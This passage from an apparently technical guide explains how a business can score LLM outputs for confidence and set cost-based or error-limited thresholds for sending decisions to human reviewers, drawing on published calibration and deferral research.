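Stated confidence is the easiest score to add to a commercial model, so it matters whether it improves in larger models. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each. ROC-AUC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, no better than chance, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Large, well-known models did not always score high, since GPT-5.4 reached only 0.649. The models were tested in March and April 2026 and are no longer the newest.

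Averages can hide subjects where a model's confidence score doesn't work. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall ROC-AUC of 0.712, but it scored 0.889 on applied and professional subjects and 0.485 on natural science, where its confidence was no better than chance. Cacioli warns that most by-subject results for individual models are unreliable, because strong models make too few errors in each subject to measure. However, the confidence intervals for these two subjects don't overlap.

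Stated confidence also depends on how you ask for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked their five models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five phrases such as "fairly confident", and for a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer lost two points and a right one earned one. The strongest correlation between any two of these measures was 0.25. Stated confidence was at least 90% in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but in about a quarter of those cases the model passed when scored on points. These were small models, but the result is a reason for the shop to test the exact wording it plans to use and retest if it changes the prompt.

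Training can improve the calibration of stated confidence without making it better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which escalation needs. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. They then trained one of the models with rewards for both correct answers and accurate confidence. Calibration error (ECE) fell, but discrimination (ROC-AUC) did not improve, because the model had learned to shift between a few common values that were right on average. This kind of training reinforces only the outputs a model produces, and this model rarely produced low confidence values. When the researchers trained it on examples covering the whole range of confidence before the reward training, both calibration and discrimination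 improved.

The most recent models look better calibrated, at least on one narrow task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared the models available in June 2026 with a group tested in July. Most of the June models were overconfident, one of them by 29 percentage points. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and the best Brier score improved from 0.098 to 0.070. These results are encouraging, but telling real faces from generated ones is very different from applying a returns policy, so they can't replace a test on refunds.

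### How a chain of thought changes the score

Suppose the shop used the probability of the word "approve" as its score. If the model answered the kettle request immediately, that probability might be 0.6. With the chain of thought quoted earlier, it might be 0.99, because the model has just written "so I'll approve it". The refund would then go out without review, even though the model never established when the kettle arrived. The score now measures whether the answer matches the reasoning, so a wrong answer can still get a high score.

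Welch and colleagues tested this explanation on models that answer questions about images. They masked every mention of the final answer in 3,900 chains of thought that contained it, then recomputed the probability of the same answer. Their measure of ranking is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The answer's probability scored 0.498 without a chain of thought and 0.141 with one. Masking the answer raised the score to 0.475, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it to 0.210, so most of the drop came from the answer's presence in the reasoning.

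The damage is greatest where an organisation can tolerate very few errors. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) studied models that classify text as safe or unsafe, or that check whether an answer is faithful to its source. When an eight-billion-parameter model they had trained to detect unsafe text wrote out its reasoning first, its accuracy rose from 76.9% to 80.6%. But when they set the threshold so that the model wrongly flagged no more than 1% of safe texts, reasoning first reduced the share of unsafe texts it caught from 40.0% to 13.8%.

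This happened because reasoning pushed the scores towards 0 and 1, including the scores of wrong answers. In one example, a user asked for a script for a one-minute YouTube video about making money with AI tools. The model first gave this harmless request a 9% probability of being unsafe, but the probability climbed to 99% as the model wrote about vulnerable people and get-rich-quick schemes. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging harmless texts like this one let most of the unsafe ones through. The shop would have the same problem if it wanted to release no more than 1% of its wrong answers, or 9 of the 900 a day. If many wrong answers have scores near 1, a threshold strict enough to stop them also stops most of the right ones.

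This doesn't happen on every task. On questions about COVID-19 research, reasoning increased one model's catch rate at the 1% limit from 26.6% to 70.6%, because the model already raised few false alarms when it reasoned.

Other kinds of score often improve with reasoning. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On one set of trivia questions, a reasoning model had an ECE of 0.029 and a ROC-AUC of 0.777, while its ordinary counterpart, with almost equal accuracy, had an ECE of 0.084 and a ROC-AUC of 0.675. However, the same reasoning model had a lower ROC-AUC than its counterpart on two sets of mathematical questions.

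Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, report a similar gap. They asked 11 models to guess the age at which a person would die, given their sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. Life tables give the true chance. The ECE was 0.037 for reasoning models and 0.150 for chat models. The prompt asked both groups to reason step by step, so the difference probably comes from how developers train reasoning models and not just from the chain of thought. Across all the tests, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. They were most overconfident on hard questions, which most need escalation.

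The timing of the confidence request also matters. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares confidence stated before and after solving a problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, ROC-AUC rose from 0.500 before to 0.791 after, though gains on factual recall were modest. One explanation, from *CALIBER* (2026), is that before reasoning a model can only estimate whether it is likely to solve this kind of question, whereas afterwards it can judge the particular answer it produced. The system needs this later estimate to decide whether to escalate.

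Agreement between separate runs is also often a better confidence score when the model reasons first. Runs can reach different conclusions even if each is sure of its own. In Welch and colleagues' tests on visual mathematics problems, agreement's ranking score nearly doubled with reasoning, from 0.345 to 0.684. On recognising pet breeds, however, where reasoning slightly reduced accuracy, the ranking score fell by half.

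These results conflict less than they appear to, because most of the harm is to one kind of score, the probability of the final answer. Averaging token probabilities over the whole chain of thought doesn't solve the problem. In *Probability is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that this score had an average ECE of 39% on mathematics problems. They got 13% by instead counting the points in the chain where two models strongly disagreed about the next token. Accuracy fell as the count rose, so the count may also help rank answers, but their main results concern calibration.

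Chegini and colleagues found a simpler remedy, which was to run the model once with reasoning and once without, then average the two scores. When one model checked answers against their sources, the average caught 58.0% of unfaithful answers at the 1% limit, compared with 39.2% with reasoning and 51.8% without. Averaging also kept the accuracy gain from reasoning. A system that already writes a chain of thought only has to generate one more short answer. In their tests, reasoning improved stated confidence, but at the 1% limit stated confidence still caught fewer unsafe texts than token probability did, and on several datasets it caught none.

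*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) finds that a larger reasoning budget can raise small models' confidence more than their accuracy on trick questions. If the shop lets its model reason for longer, a threshold of 0.85 may start to release answers that it used to escalate, so the shop should recheck the threshold whenever it raises the budget.

### Learning which answers to escalate

All of these scores estimate whether the model is right. Learning to defer, described in the first section, also accounts for whether the next decision-maker would do better. In principle this should beat a plain threshold, but a test in October 2026 found no benefit.

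Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to determine from reports of medical trials whether a treatment had significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. The model answered 92.7% of 1,218 test questions correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.017. The plain probability of its top answer worked well as a confidence score. Of the 80% of answers with the highest probabilities, 2.6% were wrong, and the top 35% contained no errors.

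Li then passed some of the questions to a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, and compared two ways of choosing them. One chose the questions whose answers had the lowest top probability, and the other used a rule learned from separate data. With 10% passed on, both methods reached 93.35% accuracy. Li detected no difference between the methods at any rate tested, from 10% to 50%, with intervals running from a loss of 0.48 percentage points to a gain of 0.41.

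This is weak evidence about human reviewers. Li deferred to a larger model rather than a person, and that model had no training for the task and was less accurate than the small one, at 87.5%. It correctly answered only 37 of the questions the small model got wrong, so even a perfect rule could have reached only 95.7%, and the learned rule saw few examples of useful deferrals. If the shop's reviewers were excellent at disputes about delivery dates but poor at spotting fraud, a learned rule would have a much clearer pattern to learn. Until the shop has enough reviewed cases to show such a pattern, a simple threshold on a good score is the sensible starting point.

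### Testing a score on the shop's own requests

Results vary between models, subjects and prompts, so published results can help the shop decide which scores to try but not which one to use. The shop could take a random sample of 1,000 decisions, have experienced staff grade every one, and compute each candidate score on all of them. The sample has to include high-scoring outputs because the worst failures are errors that get high scores.

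Comparing scores is most useful at the review load the shop can handle. Its present score puts 680 of 900 errors, or 76%, in the lowest-scoring fifth of outputs. A sample of 1,000 outputs would contain about 90 errors, so an estimate of that share would have a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points. Testing every score on the same sample makes the comparison fairer, but small differences will still be mostly luck. For a single product category with 20 errors in the sample, the margin is about 19 points, so the shop would need to grade more decisions from that category before trusting the score there.

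The shop should also choose the threshold using one set of decisions and check it on another. Alves and Vermeersch set a threshold for one of their text classifiers to give 97% accuracy, but accuracy on held-out answers was 94.2%, so the error rate was nearly twice what they intended. The probe met its targets on the held-out answers.

Finally, the test should cover the software that reads the score. In the first version of Cacioli's study, GPT-oss-120B seemed unusually bad at judging its own answers, but the program had failed to find a confidence value in 980 of the model's 1,500 responses and had filled in 50 each time. On the responses with a real value, the model's ROC-AUC was 0.80, among the best in the study. In a live system, a default value above the threshold would let every output with a missing score skip review, so the system should send those outputs to a reviewer instead.

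## Setting the threshold from the costs of errors and reviews

The shop's threshold of 0.85 has been arbitrary so far. The usual way to justify a threshold is to compare the cost of a review with what it is likely to save. Suppose a review costs $3 in staff time and a wrong decision costs the shop an average of $30 in money or lost business.

### Chow's rule

Let *p* be the chance that an output is right, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of a review. Releasing the output costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. A perfect reviewer would correct any error, so escalating the output costs *c* and nothing more. Escalation is therefore cheaper when *c* is less than (1 − *p*) × *L*. Dividing both sides by *L*, and writing *r* for *c*/*L*, gives Chow's rule:

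escalate when *p* < 1 − *r*

For the shop, *r* is 3/30, or 0.10, so the threshold is 0.90. The kettle request scored 0.78. Releasing that answer would cost 0.22 × $30, or $6.60, on average, so a $3 review is worth it.

### Allowing for reviewers' mistakes

Chow's rule assumes that reviewers are always right. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general rule for systems in which one model passes difficult cases to another. The first model should pass a case on when the second model's probability of being right exceeds its own by more than the cost of using the second model.

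The same reasoning works for human reviewers. If the output is wrong, which has a chance of 1 − *p*, the reviewer corrects it with probability *d*, the catch rate. If it is right, the reviewer spoils it with probability *f*, the false-overturn rate. A review is worth its cost when

(1 − *p*) × *d* − *p* × *f* > *r*

which rearranges to

escalate when *p* < (*d* − *r*) / (*d* + *f*)

With *d* = 1 and *f* = 0, this is Chow's rule again. It assumes that wrongly overturning a correct answer costs as much as any other error.

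The table applies the rule to the shop's five score bands. The dollar figures are the average net gain per review, rounded to the nearest ten cents.

| | Perfect reviewer | *d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.05 | *d* = 0.6, *f* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Band 99% correct | −$2.70 | −$4.20 | −$4.30 |
| Band 92% correct | −$0.60 | −$2.50 | −$2.90 |
| Band 80% correct | $3.00 | $0.60 | −$0.60 |
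| Band 60% correct | $9.00 | $5.70 | $3.30 |
| Band 40% correct | $15.00 | $10.80 | $7.20 |

Poorer reviewers justify fewer escalations, because each review still costs $3 but corrects fewer errors on average. In the band that is 80% correct, 100 reviews cost $300. Reviewers with a catch rate of 0.8 correct 16 of the 20 errors and spoil 4 of the 80 correct answers, a net gain of 12 right decisions, worth $360. With a catch rate of 0.6, the net gain is 8 decisions, worth $240, so the band is no longer worth reviewing. The kettle's 0.78 is just above the new threshold of 0.77, so the shop would release that answer too.

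Reviews can add errors even when they are free. With *r* = 0, *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05, the threshold is 0.8/0.85, or 0.94. Above that, reviewers spoil more answers than they correct, which is why the shop's errors rose when people reviewed everything. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) state more generally that escalating a group of cases improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases. They tested this on a model that uses weather and river-flow data to judge whether a river is too warm for salmon. They predicted from the principle that review would begin to help at a reviewer accuracy of about 93%, and in the test it began to help between 90% and 95%.

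*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a version of the rule that needs only one figure for the reviewer, the chance *e* that a decision is still wrong after review. Escalation is then worthwhile when *p* < 1 − *e* − *r*. This version is easier to use, but *e* depends on which cases are in the queue. At a threshold of 0.85, 10.1% of the shop's reviewed decisions end up wrong, and using that rate as *e* gives a threshold of 0.80. For outputs close to the threshold, the rate is about 7.7%, which gives the correct threshold of 0.82.

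### Calibrated scores or a sweep

These formulas treat the score as a probability, so they work only if the score is calibrated. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that a constant bias in the score shifts the effective threshold by the same amount, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias. If the shop's scores were all 0.10 too high, a threshold of 0.82 would release answers with only a 72% chance of being right. With the halved scores from the previous section, the same threshold would escalate every answer.

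Calibration matters most near the threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold *p* is on. If the shop's system gave a score of 0.5 to answers that were right 30% of the time, it would still escalate them, as it would with an accurate score of 0.3.

Hendrickx and colleagues advise against Chow's rule when the probabilities are estimates, as they always are in practice, and prefer to derive the threshold from observed error rates. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) cites experiments on real data in which that approach did better than Chow's rule. The simplest way to do this is a sweep, in which the shop takes a set of graded decisions, calculates the total cost at each possible threshold, and picks the threshold with the lowest total cost.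 Here is a sweep of the day's 10,000 decisions.

| Threshold | Reviews | Perfect reviewer | *d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.05 | *d* = 0.6, *f* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 0 | $27,000 | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| 0.50 | 400 | $21,000 | $22,680 | $24,120 |
| 0.70 | 1,000 | $15,600 | $19,260 | **$22,140** |
| 0.85 | 2,000 | **$12,600** | **$18,660** | $22,740 |
| 0.95 | 4,000 | $13,800 | $23,580 | $28,620 |
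| Review everything | 10,000 | $30,000 | $49,050 | $54,450 |

For example, at a threshold of 0.85 and a catch rate of 0.8, 2,000 reviews cost $6,000 and the 422 remaining errors cost $12,660. The sweep agrees with the formula as closely as five bands allow. It would also work on the halved scores, but it still requires estimates of *d* and *f*, which grading the model's answers doesn't provide.

A sample of realistic size leaves the best threshold uncertain. Among 1,000 graded decisions, about 100 would be in the 0.70 to 0.85 band, and about 20 of those would be wrong, an error rate of 20% with a margin of about eight percentage points. With a catch rate of 0.8, the band is worth reviewing only if more than 17.6% of its answers are wrong, and the true rate could be above or below that. Reviewing the band saves only $600 a day, about 3% of the total cost. A threshold of 0.95 would be a much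 bigger mistake, adding $4,920 a day.

Sweeps can also be run on ungraded data, but then they depend on calibration again. Muric and Minton tried 900 pairs of cut-offs on their system for matching database records. They had no graded answers, so they calculated the errors from the system's scores. They estimated that the system could reach an F1 score above 0.985 with people reviewing fewer than 3% of record pairs. (F1 combines the share of reported matches that are real with the share of real matches found, and its maximum is 1.) If the system was overconfident, the true result would be worse, and the sweep would not detect this.

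### Leaving the decision to the model

An organisation could instead tell the model what errors and reviews cost, and ask it whether to act or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. Each prompt included a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the accuracy of the hints to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

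The implicit thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models that escalated most cases even when the hint was very accurate. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. Switching models could therefore change the escalation rate drastically, even if the prompt and costs stayed the same.

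The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% confidence the right threshold for acting. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices between acting and escalating rose from 64.7% to 75.8%, and to 87.1% when it also reasoned for longer. Qwen3.5-9B's share barely changed without reasoning (from 62.0% to 63.9%) but reached 78.8% with it.

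Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation raised its share of correct choices to nearly 100%. However, the prompt included the accuracy, so the model only had to copy a number and do some arithmetic. Without that number, the model made up an accuracy, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%. Ordinary software can do the arithmetic without mistakes, so it makes more sense to use the model for the score and apply the threshold in code. Newer models may follow cost instructions better, but a threshold in code is also easier to inspect and change.

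### A test in content moderation

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, applied a cost-based threshold to content moderation, where language models decide whether posts break a platform's rules. They considered four kinds of signal that a model's verdict might be wrong:

- the probabilities the model gave to the possible verdicts
- the probabilities of the words in its chain of thought
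- its stated confidence
- whether it answered that the evidence was inconclusive or that the rules didn't cover the case

They trained ridge regression, a simple statistical model, on graded examples to combine the signals into a probability that the verdict was correct. They left the chain-of-thought signals out of their reported results because prompting for a chain of thought had inflated the models' confidence and worsened calibration. They give no figures for this, but it fits the previous section's results on the probability of the final answer.

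One dataset had 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and the other had 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The cost of a review was the reviewer's time multiplied by an hourly rate, and the cost of an error was the estimated business lost when customers leave. The ratio of the two was about 0.64, far above the shop's 0.10. A sweep on separate validation data determined the threshold.

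On the texts, the trained predictor ranked GPT-4o mini's verdicts much better than the best single signal did, with a ROC-AUC of 0.93 compared with 0.84. Results on the videos were mixed, and for some models the predictor ranked verdicts worse than a single signal did. For GPT-4o mini on the texts, Bachar and colleagues report that the cheapest single signal, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely verdicts, led to 331 escalations and a cost of $132. The trained predictor reduced these to 148 escalations and $38.

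The escalation figures are sound, but the cost figures count errors twice. In the notation used above, the paper's formula is

cost = *L* × (errors released) + (*c* − *L*) × (errors escalated) + *c* × (correct verdicts escalated)

Catching an error already saves *L* by removing it from the first term, but the second term subtracts *L* again. The total cost should be *L* × (errors released) + *c* × (all escalations).

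Bachar and colleagues don't publish corrected totals, but the figures they do publish are enough to calculate them:

1. Releasing everything costs $127 and lets through all 150 errors in the test set, so an error costs 127/150, or about $0.85. A review costs 0.64 times as much, or about $0.54.
2. Every error is either released or escalated, so the paper's formula simplifies to 2*L* × (errors released) − $127 + *c* × (all escalations).
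3. For the single signal, 331 reviews cost $179. A reported cost of $132 then implies that 47 errors were released, which cost $40. The corrected total is $219.
4. For the trained predictor, 148 reviews cost $80. A reported cost of $38 implies that 50 errors were released, which cost $42. The corrected total is $123, allowing for rounding.

| | Release everything | Best single signal | Trained predictor |
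|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations | 0 | 331 | 148 |
| Errors caught | 0 | 103 | 100 |
| Errors released | 150 | 47 | 50 |
| Reported cost | $127 | $132 | $38 |
| Recalculated cost | $127 | $219 | $123 |

The trained predictor is still clearly better than the single signal, since it catches almost as many errors with fewer than half the reviews. But it saves only about $4 compared with releasing everything, instead of the reported $89. The calculation also assumes perfect reviewers. If they missed more than about 5% of the errors they saw, the $4 saving would disappear. Applying the same correction to the other six models tested on the texts gives costs of $128 to $164 with the trained predictor, so releasing everything would have been slightly or considerably cheaper for all of them.

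The double counting also affected the choice of threshold. At a cost ratio of 0.64, Chow's rule is to escalate only when the verdict has less than a 36% chance of being right. Under the paper's formula, the break-even point is 68%, as if reviews cost half as much. A sweep with the correct formula would have led to fewer escalations and might have found a threshold with a lower total cost for both methods.

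Reviews were too expensive in this example for escalation to save much. At the shop's ratio of 0.10, the same 148 escalations by the trained predictor would cut the total cost by 57%. Bachar and colleagues say that changing the ratio doesn't alter their conclusions, but the figures they give in support can't be right, because with the decisions held fixed, the cost can only rise as reviews become more expensive. Their figure for GPT-4o mini falls from 78 to 38 as the ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.64, then climbs to 178 at 0.9.

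### Costs that differ between cases

Error costs vary widely around the $30 average. If a wrong decision costs the shop roughly the price of the item, a mistake about a phone case might cost $8 and one about a laptop $400, so no single threshold suits both. Lonkar describes similar variation in financial documents, where misreading a letter in a paragraph matters much less than turning 1,250.00 into 12,500.00.

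The theory can handle this. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the cost of rejection in Chow's rule can differ for every case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) also lets the cost depend on the right answer and on what the expert decides. In practice, the shop could calculate the expected gain from each review and escalate when it is positive:

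gain = *L* × [(1 − *p*) × *d* − *p* × *f*] − *c*

With a catch rate of 0.8 and a false-overturn rate of 0.05, reviewing a phone-case decision with a score of 0.60 has an expected gain of −$0.68, so the shop releases it. Reviewing a laptop decision with a score of 0.90 has an expected gain of $11, so a reviewer sees it. This approach would give customers with small claims less protection from mistakes, which the shop may not want even if it is cheaper.

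The cost of an error can also depend on which answer the model gives. In Yu and colleagues' example, missing that the river is too warm costs 100 times as much as a review, while a false alarm costs three times as much as a review. If the reviewer is always right, the system should escalate a "safe" verdict when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, but a "too warm" verdict only when that chance is above 33%.

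With fallible reviewers, unequal costs affect both sides of the calculation. Suppose a wrong approval costs the shop $30 but a wrong refusal costs $90, because the customer never comes back. A reviewer who wrongly overturns an approval then creates a $90 error. If *K* is the cost of a wrong overturn, the threshold becomes

(*d* × *L* − *c*) / (*d* × *L* + *f* × *K*)

This gives thresholds of 0.94 for refusals and 0.74 for approvals, compared with 0.82 for both when the costs were equal. The shop would now release the kettle approval, which scored 0.78, because a reviewer's mistake would cost three times as much as the model's.

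When errors are very costly, the threshold depends on small probabilities that are hard to estimate. Yu and colleagues compared Chow's rule, applied to the model's own confidence, with a separate model trained to predict errors from six kinds of signal. The separate model ranked errors slightly better (ROC-AUC of 0.889 compared with 0.869), but it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%, and its average daily cost was 0.567 reviews instead of 0.416. It had to detect a 1% risk of error after training on 1,195 cases, fewer than 100 of them errors. Training a separate model did better than Chow's rule for only six of 12 versions of the river model.

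Reviewers may also be better at some cases than others. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the priority of a review should depend on the chance of an error, its impact, and whether review can help. The shop's reviewers may well find the right answer if they can look up the kettle's shipping method, but they can only guess if the carrier has lost the record. Suppose that when they guess, their catch rate is 0.5 and their false-overturn rate is 0.3. The threshold is then (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.5 + 0.3), or 0.50, and the kettle decision is not worth a review. Jitkrittum and colleagues also show that a threshold on the model's confidence alone can waste effort when some cases are unclear to everyone.

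### Costs that are hard to price

The shop can measure the cost of a review from wages and the time each one takes, but it has to estimate the cost of an error. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, define it as the most an organisation would pay to avoid one error. As an example, they estimate the cost of a mistaken medical diagnosis from American malpractice claims. They take the average payout as $500,000 and assume that one diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a claim, that two-thirds of claims involve a real error, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The expected payout for each wrong diagnosis is then

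$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) ≈ $333

Such estimates depend heavily on the assumed error rate. If one diagnosis in 20 were wrong, the same payouts would be spread over five times as many errors, and the figure would fall to $67. The figure also covers only what the doctor or insurer pays, not the harm to patients who never sue. From the patients' point of view, a hospital that set its threshold this way would review far too few cases.

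The price of a review can also understate its full cost. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes the delay that each review causes for other work in the queue. If that delay costs the shop $2 per review, the full cost is $5, and the threshold for reviewers with a catch rate of 0.8 falls from 0.82 to 0.75, so the band that is 80% correct is no longer worth reviewing.

When the cost of an error is uncertain, the shop can use the average cost, as long as the cost is unrelated to whether the model is right. If an error is equally likely to cost $10 or $90, the best single threshold is the one for $50. Zellinger and Thomson also suggest repeating the calculation over a range of costs, since the best choice often stays the same. The table does this for the shop with $3 reviews, a catch rate of 0.8 and a false-overturn rate of 0.05. The last column counts the outputs in every band that is worth reviewing as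 a whole.

| Cost of an error | Threshold | Reviews a day |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.59 | 400 |
| $20 | 0.76 | 1,000 |
| $30 | 0.82 | 2,000 |
| $60 | 0.88 | 2,000 |
| $300 | 0.93 | 4,000 |

The threshold is more sensitive to changes in the cost of an error when that cost is low. Tripling the cost from $10 to $30 raises the threshold by 0.23, while increasing it tenfold from $30 to $300 raises the threshold by only 0.11. The threshold can never exceed 0.94, the limit if reviews were free. Any error cost between $25 and about $167 leads to the same 2,000 reviews a day, so the shop doesn't need a precise figure. But its $30 estimate is near the bottom of that range, so it should check whether a typical error might cost less than $25.

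## Setting the threshold to keep errors under a limit

Some organisations can't or don't want to put a price on an error. Instead, a contract, a regulator or a manager may set a maximum error rate. The organisation then looks for the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate under that limit, because it needs the fewest reviews. Suppose the shop's managers set a limit of 3%.

### Which errors the limit covers

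At a threshold of 0.70, the shop releases 420 wrong outputs a day, which is 4.7% of the 9,000 released outputs or 4.2% of all 10,000. A third error rate includes every decision that is still wrong after review, including the reviewers' mistakes. The last column below is calculated for the shop's usual reviewers, who have a catch rate of 0.8 and a false-overturn rate of 0.05.

| Threshold | Errors among released outputs | Released errors as a share of all outputs | Wrong decisions after review |
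|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4.7% | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| 0.85 | 2.75% | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| 0.95 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

A 3% limit allows a threshold of 0.85 under either of the first two definitions. Under the third, no threshold meets the limit. At 0.95, the reviewers would have to catch just over 90% of the errors they see, instead of 80%, to bring the final rate down to 3%.

The error rate among released outputs is the chance that a customer whose request skips review gets a wrong output. The error rate among all outputs better measures total damage, but it can look low just because the system releases very little. If the shop released only the 400 outputs in its lowest band, 240 of them would be wrong. That is 60% of the released outputs but only 2.4% of all outputs, which is within the limit. So suppose the shop applies its limit to released outputs.

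### Certifying a threshold from graded outputs

The shop doesn't know its true error rates and has to estimate them from a sample. The following procedure gives it a threshold that it can be 95% confident in:

1. Choose the limit, the confidence level and a list of candidate thresholds before looking at any grades.
2. Grade a random sample of outputs, including high-scoring ones.
3. Start with the strictest threshold. Count the graded outputs that it would release (*n*) and the errors among them (*k*).
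4. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. This is the largest rate *R* at which a sample of *n* outputs would still have at least a 5% chance of containing *k* errors or fewer.
5. If the bound is within the limit, the threshold passes, so move to the next one down. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

Suppose the shop grades 1,000 outputs and the sample happens to match the true rates exactly.

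| Threshold | Released outputs in the sample | Errors | Observed rate | Upper 95% bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 2.0% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 800 | 22 | 2.75% | 3.9% | Fail |

The shop has to use a threshold of 0.95, although 0.85 would keep it under the limit. It escalates 4,000 outputs a day instead of 2,000 only because it has too few labels. A threshold of 0.85 would have passed only if the sample had contained 15 or fewer errors, which would happen less than one time in ten with a true error rate of 2.75%.

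Even with 10,000 labels, the shop would find about 220 errors in 8,000 released outputs, which puts the upper bound at 3.07%, just over the limit. The true error rate is so close to the limit that the shop would need about 16,000 labels for a 50% chance of passing and about 35,000 for an 80% chance.

The extra labels may still be worth paying for. At $3 each, the 2,000 extra reviews cost $6,000 a day. If grading an output also costs $3, another 34,000 labels would cost as much as 17 days of extra reviews. But the shop has to fix the size of the new sample in advance. If it keeps adding labels until 0.85 passes, the threshold gets repeated chances to pass by luck, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

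A finer list of thresholds lets the shop escalate fewer outputs. Suppose that 1,200 of the 2,000 outputs in the 0.85 to 0.95 band score at least 0.90, and 72 of those are wrong. The original sample would contain about 13 errors in 720 outputs at a threshold of 0.90. The upper bound on the error rate is 2.9%, so 0.90 passes and the shop escalates 2,800 outputs a day.

### Why the best-looking threshold is unreliable

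Using the lowest threshold with an observed error rate under 3% is an obvious shortcut, but with many closely spaced thresholds it puts the true error rate over the limit in about half of all samples. As the threshold falls, the true rate climbs gradually through 3%. The shortcut stops roughly where the observed rate reaches 3%, and the observed rate is about as likely to be too low as too high. In the sample above, the shortcut gives 0.85, which happens to be fine.

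Brom and Li (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured how often each method chose a threshold that missed its accuracy target. They tested two typed-decision models, Jev and Laya, which return probabilities instead of text. The models had to pick out what a user was asking for from five options. Brom and Li treated 2,000 graded answers as the whole population and drew thousands of samples of 1,000 from it. Where the target was demanding enough to matter, the shortcut missed it in 39% to 53% of samples.

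Using the upper bound instead of the observed rate helps, but it isn't enough if the shop then picks the lowest threshold that passes anywhere on the list. Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a threshold whose true error rate is over the limit. Across 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one such mistake could reach 64%. The thresholds share most of their data, so the actual chance is lower, but it can still exceed 5%.

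Stopping at the first failure solves this without a stricter bound. The shop can end up with a bad threshold only if it passes the strictest bad one on its list, because failing that one would end the testing. The chance of wrongly passing it is at most 5%, however many other thresholds are on the list.

### Learn then Test

The procedure above is a special case of a general method from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). For each candidate threshold, the method assumes the error rate is over the limit and calculates how likely a sample with so few errors would be. If the true rate at 0.85 were exactly 3%, a sample would have 22 errors or fewer about 39% of the time, so the shop has little reason to rule out that rate. At 0.95, a sample would have six errors or fewer only about 0.1% of the time if the true rate were 3%.

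With a limit of 3% and a confidence level of 95%, the guarantee is that at least 95% of samples lead to a threshold with a true error rate of 3% or less. The rest may lead to a higher error rate, and the shop can't tell whether its own sample is one of them. The method needs no assumptions about how the model works or whether its scores are calibrated. If the scores are poor, the shop has to review more outputs, but the guarantee still holds.

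Angelopoulos and colleagues also show how to enforce several limits at once. The shop could set one limit for wrong approvals and another for wrong refusals, and accept a threshold only if it passed both tests.

Brom and Li made 190 comparisons of the two methods on data like the graded sample, counting a method as failing if clearly more than 5% of samples led to a threshold that missed the target. Learn then Test never failed, while the shortcut failed in 147 comparisons. Learn then Test also required extra reviews, and how many depended on the target. For Jev on Portuguese requests, it released 97.4% of answers at a 95% accuracy target, compared with 99.3% for the shortcut. At a 99% target, it released only 33.8%, compared with 84.8%.

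Stricter error limits require more graded outputs to rule out luck as the reason for a low error rate. Even if every graded output above a threshold is correct, the sample must contain at least 99 of them for the threshold to pass a 3% limit, and at least 299 to pass a 1% limit.

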